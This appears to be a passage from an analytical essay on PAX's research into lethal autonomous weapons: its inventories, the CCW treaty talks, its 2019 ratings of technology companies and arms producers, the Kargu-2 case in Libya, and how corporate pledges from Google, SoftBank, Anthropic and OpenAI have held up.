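Much of the evidence in both reports comes from the companies that sell the weapons. Slijper says some of these companies misuse both "autonomous" and "automated", so they may overstate a weapon's autonomy to impress buyers or understate it to avoid controversy.

His entries contain several examples of conflicting or missing information. The Polish maker of the Warmate, a loitering munition, calls it "autonomous and independent" but also says an operator checks that the target is real. BAE Systems stressed that a human operator controlled its Taranis drone, while The Times reported that the company was preparing for a possible autonomous strike capability. The Pentagon described the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, as only semi-autonomous, but officials and the manufacturer would not say how it selects targets because the information was classified.

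Announcements can also be misleading. In 2017 the Russian gun manufacturer Kalashnikov said it had developed a combat module that used neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. By April 2019 no such product seemed to be on the market.

For these reasons, PAX declined in both reports to draw conclusions from the claimed levels of autonomy. Slijper and colleagues did not fully keep to this in 2019. Their main findings listed increasing autonomy in all seven countries and named two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the SkyStriker, as the most striking examples. Yet they quote a description of the SkyStriker that mentions "operator-designated targets". If that is accurate, a person chooses its targets, so it may not be a lethal autonomous weapon under PAX's definition.

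They also saw clear signs of an AI arms race in the new military programmes, rising investment and officials' fear of falling behind. When the report came out, PAX warned that lethal autonomous weapons seemed inevitable unless governments and companies acted quickly. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that governments were investing heavily in military AI, with only part of the work concerning weapons that choose their own targets. The rest included image analysis and research into making AI easier to understand.

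### Ukraine, Gaza and the treaty talks

The war in Ukraine has since given armies a strong reason to automate the last stage of an attack. Both sides jam each other's drones, and both have used software that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails. Typically the operator still picks the target and the drone completes the attack alone. Slijper described this kind of gradual change. Activists say that forces have used drones that strike entirely independently in some conflict zones, but still not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

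In Gaza, the Israeli army has used AI systems to suggest people and buildings as targets, and officers have approved the strikes. Slijper's inventory has no category for this, because the weapon that hits the target may be an ordinary bomb. If officers approve the suggestions with little checking, people lose control at the planning stage, and a ban on weapons that select their own targets might not cover these systems.

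The treaty talks have moved much more slowly. In November 2018 Russia tried to limit the following year's CCW meetings to five days instead of ten, and states settled on seven. Campaigners had hoped for a treaty by 2021, but Slijper admitted in his 2020 interview that this would not happen. Because of the CCW's consensus rule, he expected supporters of a treaty eventually to ask whether they should negotiate it elsewhere, as happened with landmines.

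The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to discuss what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of that year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

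Løvold (2026) traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, it replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which might be only partly binding. Early on Saturday 21 November, Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by about 3:30 a.m.

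States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any government can block that. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted. ABC News reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

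Løvold concluded that states wanting rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW, the choice Slijper had anticipated in 2020. A separate treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States. But neither country has joined the landmine treaty, and if they also stayed out of this one, it would not bind two of the leading developers of autonomous weapons.

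## Surveys of technology companies and arms producers

PAX could learn from brochures and trade magazines what companies were selling, but seldom what they would refuse to build. In 2019 it therefore sent a short survey to 50 technology companies and another to 50 arms producers, and combined the replies with its own research in public sources. The results appeared in August as *Don't be evil?*, which Slijper wrote with three colleagues, and in November as *Slippery Slope*, which he wrote alone.

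### Companies, questions and replies

The 50 technology companies came from 12 countries and worked in six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software, pattern recognition, autonomous drones and ground robots. They ranged from Apple and Samsung to small start-ups. PAX asked them about their current activities and their policies on autonomous weapons. At least 11 replied, judging by the answers quoted in PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* and in Gronlund's company-by-company summary, *New Report* (2019).

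To survey the arms industry, Slijper started with companies in the top 20 of two separate rankings of arms producers. He added smaller firms from the top 100 that were active in unmanned systems and about a dozen niche producers from outside the top 100. Because he deliberately selected relevant companies, the results cannot show what share of the whole industry has a policy.

In the November survey, PAX asked each company whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or their key components. PAX also asked whether the company had a policy to avoid contributing to them and, if so, whether it would share that policy. PAX received 11 replies, eight of which answered the questions. European companies were much more willing to reply than American ones. The Israeli company Elbit referred PAX to its published information, and Israel Aerospace Industries declined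 to take part.

PAX then rated each company on three criteria. Two were the same in both surveys: whether the company developed technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, and whether it had committed itself not to contribute to them. The other criterion was work on relevant military projects in August and work on increasingly autonomous weapons in November. The ratings followed these rules, with the number of companies in brackets:

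| Rating | Technology companies (August) | Arms producers (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Has an explicit policy to keep its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons (7) | Explains in its reply how it ensures human control (4) |
| Medium concern | Does relevant military work but replies that it is not working on autonomous weapons; or has no known military work and does not reply (22) | Does relevant work and explains in its reply how it ensures human control; or has no known relevant work and does not reply (16) |
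| High concern | Does relevant military work and does not reply (21) | Does relevant work and gives no meaningful reply (30) |

The seven technology companies with the best rating were Google, SoftBank, Animal Dynamics, Arbe Robotics, General Robotics, Hivemapper and VisionLabs. Companies rated as high concern included Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Oracle, Palantir and Anduril, a young American defence technology company.

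Among arms producers, PAX gave its best rating to Leonardo of Italy, QinetiQ of Britain, the Estonian robot maker Milrem, and Arquus, Volvo's French military vehicle subsidiary. The high-concern group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon, three of the world's five largest arms producers. It also included Israel Aerospace Industries, Elbit and Rafael from Israel, AVIC and CASC from China, Rostec from Russia and STM from Turkey.

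### What the ratings measure

PAX's ratings depend on what companies disclose and promise as well as what they make. STM makes the Kargu, a small loitering munition, and did not answer the survey, so PAX rated it high concern. If STM had explained how an operator keeps control of each attack, it would have qualified for medium concern while selling the same drone. PAX rated a company with no known relevant work medium concern if it did not answer.

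In August, General Robotics, which sells an armed robot called Dogo to counter-terrorist units, received the best rating, while Apple, with no military project listed against it, was rated of medium concern. This fits what PAX was asking, since a person operates Dogo by remote control and the company's chief executive had told PAX that a human must make the final decision. PAX also stated in November that its ratings ignored other controversial weapons and export destinations, the subjects on which Slijper had spent most of his career, so an arms producer rated "best practice" could still be selling to a government he would want to see embargoed.

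Other ratings are harder to explain. Percepto, an Israeli maker of industrial patrol drones, replied that its work had nothing to do with lethal weapons. It had no known military project and so met neither criterion for medium concern, but it still received that rating. The Chinese facial recognition company Yitu received a high concern rating for police use of its technology, although the rule refers to military work. Its competitor Megvii, which also wanted to help the police, received a medium concern rating.

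Silence is also weak evidence about a company's intentions. Large companies ignore many surveys, and their lawyers may advise against answering questions about military contracts. Some companies may never have received the questions. Slijper explained in a note that the only public email addresses he could find for four large Chinese arms producers did not work. One of the four, CASC, had no contact form on its website either. PAX still put CASC in the high-concern group, partly for failing to give a meaningful reply. The concern had some basis because CASC makes loitering munitions, but the company's silence added no evidence.

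PAX had good reasons to rate companies on disclosure. Outsiders could not inspect the targeting software, but a company could publish its policy without revealing military secrets, and a poor rating gave it a reason to do so. The ratings are a useful record of which companies had made a public commitment by 2019, but a much less useful guide to which were closest to building a lethal autonomous weapon.

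### Medium concern or best practice?

In August, the two better ratings had reasonably distinct criteria. A company that denied working on autonomous weapons was rated "medium concern", and one with a policy against contributing to them was rated "best practice". IBM, for example, confirmed that it was not developing such weapons, but did not receive the top rating.

The November definitions of medium concern and best practice overlapped, since an arms producer that did relevant work and explained how it kept humans in control met both. Slijper's conclusions suggest that he separated the two categories by how clear a company's answer was. He wrote that the four best-practice companies had "clearly set out" their safeguards, while BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, ST Engineering and Thales had denied making lethal autonomous weapons but had less clear positions. The latter four presumably received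 medium concern. The August rule describes this division better than the November one.

Only eight arms producers answered the questions, and four of them were rated best practice, so at least 12 of the 16 medium-concern companies had given no substantive answer. Most of that group were companies that PAX did not know to be doing relevant work, rather than companies with a partly satisfactory policy.

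BAE told PAX that it supported its customers' view that "there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper objected that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control". He had noticed that BAE went further in 2018, when it told a German campaign group that a human should always be in the loop for decisions on lethal force.

But the answer from Leonardo, a best-practice company, had a similar weakness. Leonardo accepted both "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person approves an attack, and "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which a person supervises and can step in. With the second kind, the operator may not have enough time to intervene.

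Leonardo also co-owns the missile maker MBDA with BAE and Airbus. MBDA makes the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for targets matching a stored type. Slijper quoted researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who called it the only guided munition then in service that could select its own targets and said it had no mode with a human in the loop after launch. A person chooses the area and the type of target, which may be enough control if the area is small and contains only enemy tanks. Leonardo's answer did not establish whether it was enough in this case, and the best-practice rating makes the case look clearer than it was.

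Milrem makes THeMIS, a tracked robot vehicle on which several arms producers have mounted weapons. Milrem told PAX that only the vehicle's driving was autonomous, so it was "simply not possible to autonomously target". Yet in 2019 MBDA presented a plan to fit THeMIS with six Brimstone missiles. Milrem's statement about the vehicle could remain true while a partner supplied a weapon that selected targets. Milrem replied that it chose partners who shared its values, which is difficult for an outsider to check.

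### Asking companies to draw a line

Slijper wanted companies to state publicly what they would not build. In *Slippery Slope* he argued that every company that speaks out strengthens the norm of human control. He did not expect this to be enough, because without a legal ban an arms race would probably push less responsible companies to remove that control.

Both reports recommended that companies commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, adopt a policy that puts the commitment into practice, and tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss their concerns. The policy is the most demanding of the three. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* suggests that it include the same ethics reviews and contract clauses that PAX later recommended to universities. Some companies already had similar measures. VisionLabs, a Russian facial recognition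 company, banned military use in its contracts and said it monitored what its partners built.

By contrast, Hivemapper, an American mapping company, mainly expressed a hope. Its founder told PAX that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control" of lethal decisions. This statement placed few limits on how customers could use the company's software.

Slijper also noticed that once the public debate began, many arms producers changed their wording from "autonomous" to a "human in the loop". Lockheed Martin, for example, called its LRASM anti-ship missile autonomous until 2014. The new wording may reflect changes to the weapons, but companies may also have changed the wording alone.

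Some in the industry supported his position. In early 2019, the main German industry association called for a binding ban. Patrice Caine, the head of Thales, told journalists that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots". Alex Caccia of Animal Dynamics, a British drone company, agreed that governments should legislate against harmful uses, but thought trying to stop the development of autonomy itself was futile. The founder of SparkCognition, an American AI company of high concern, opposed restrictions because he believed they would slow innovation. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, defended military contracts more generally, saying the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

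### Press coverage

The August survey attracted more attention than most of Slijper's earlier work, largely because it named famous companies. In PAX's press release he asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying that they're currently developing these highly controversial weapons". The question was effective publicity, but it encouraged readers to treat a missing denial as a sign of guilt. *Don't be evil?*, PAX's web page for the report, went further and stated that the two companies had "refused to say no to killer robots", when they had only not answered a survey.

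News reports strengthened the claim further. PAX had written that these companies "might" be putting the world at risk. In *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'*, Ahmed (2019) dropped the "might" and wrote that, according to the report, they were doing so "through killer robot development". The South China Morning Post also ran the story, written for AFP, as *US tech giants 'putting world at risk of killer AI', study finds*. Most of the projects listed for the three companies named in the story's opening sentence were cloud computing, headsets, facial recognition and chips, which can support a weapon but are not weapons themselves.

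The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* gave a more accurate summary by leading with the small number of companies that had a policy. An opinion article in the International Business Times called the survey "vitally important". The November report received less coverage. Messier's *Are Killer Robots Closer Than We Think?* (2019), a short item for a technology trade site, probably refers to it.

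### The Kargu in Libya

The Kargu soon became the most famous weapon in either survey. It weighs less than 7 kg, has a range of 15 km and can stay in the air for 30 minutes. By late 2019 STM had delivered about 150 to the Turkish armed forces and was adding facial recognition. Slijper quoted a company video that advertised an ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". He also quoted *New Scientist*, which concluded that Turkey would be the first country to use drones that could find, track and kill people without human intervention. The magazine's claim goes further than the video's, because a drone that searches for people selects its own targets instead of attacking a place chosen by a soldier.

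In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that, a year earlier, forces of the Turkish-backed government had pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops, and that the autonomous weapons needed no data link to an operator to attack. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a killer robot had attacked people.

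The panel's evidence does not establish that. The panel did not make clear whether the Kargu or ordinary armed drones carried out particular attacks, and it wrote that the forces "remotely engaged" their targets, which suggests an operator. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu. It described what the weapon was programmed to do, but gave no evidence of which mode soldiers had used. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu was present, but usually not whether a person selected its target.

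STM's chief executive, Murat İkinci, later denied that the drone could choose and attack a target without an operator's command. Such an explanation would have improved STM's rating in 2019. But his denial was hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advertising, and nobody outside the company and the armed forces could test it. The case supports Slijper's choice of loitering munitions as the weapons to watch, but it does not prove that one has killed autonomously.

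### How long a company promise lasts

SoftBank earned its best-practice rating by telling PAX that it had no weapons business and no plans for military technology. This assurance mattered mainly because SoftBank owned Boston Dynamics, known for its four-legged robots. In 2021 SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, and the assurance had not covered a future owner. Hyundai's subsidiary Hyundai Rotem makes tanks and was competing for a contract to build armed ground robots when *Slippery Slope* came out.

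In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, as reported in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). According to Fortune (2022), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the pledge seemed to apply only to certain mobile robots and their software, and did not rule out working with armed forces. The signatories also did not oppose all armed robots.

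Google made the most influential promise, in response to protests by its employees. It had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in April 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against it. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people. In 2019 it told PAX that it had since reviewed more than 100 projects. Even the original promise did not rule out all military work, because the words "principal purpose" allowed cloud services and image analysis with many uses.

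In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In its revised principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, cited global competition in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. Google may still refuse particular weapons projects, but it no longer has the explicit policy that earned it PAX's best rating.

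PAX had rated Google "best practice" and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle "high concern". The difference between Google and these rivals had already narrowed in December 2022, when the Pentagon shared a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among all four companies. The contract replaced JEDI, which the Pentagon had cancelled.

Anduril now openly makes weapons, including loitering munitions and unmanned combat aircraft. In February 2025 it took over Microsoft's troubled programme to build headsets for the US Army, one of the projects behind Microsoft's high-concern rating. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, rejects PAX's ethical argument. He has said that a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank is no more moral than a weapon that can. This is a reasonable criticism of landmines, which most countries have banned, but it does not show that a weapon with better sensors should attack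 without a person's approval.

Suppliers have difficulty enforcing their own rules because a cloud company often cannot see what its customers do with its services. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, but only after journalists at *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The case concerned surveillance, but the same problem would arise with targeting.

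PAX's advice to put limits into military contracts was tested hardest in early 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had agreed to work for the Pentagon but refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, with support from Microsoft, which said AI should not be used to start a war without human control. This was closer to an answer than anything Microsoft had given PAX in 2019, but it covered only the decision to start a war, which is much rarer than the decision to select a target.

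Anthropic's position was also more limited than the one PAX recommends. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time and announced that its models would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was weaker, barring such use only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon's directive is vague about human control and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the Pentagon largely decides how much the promise restricts its use of the models.
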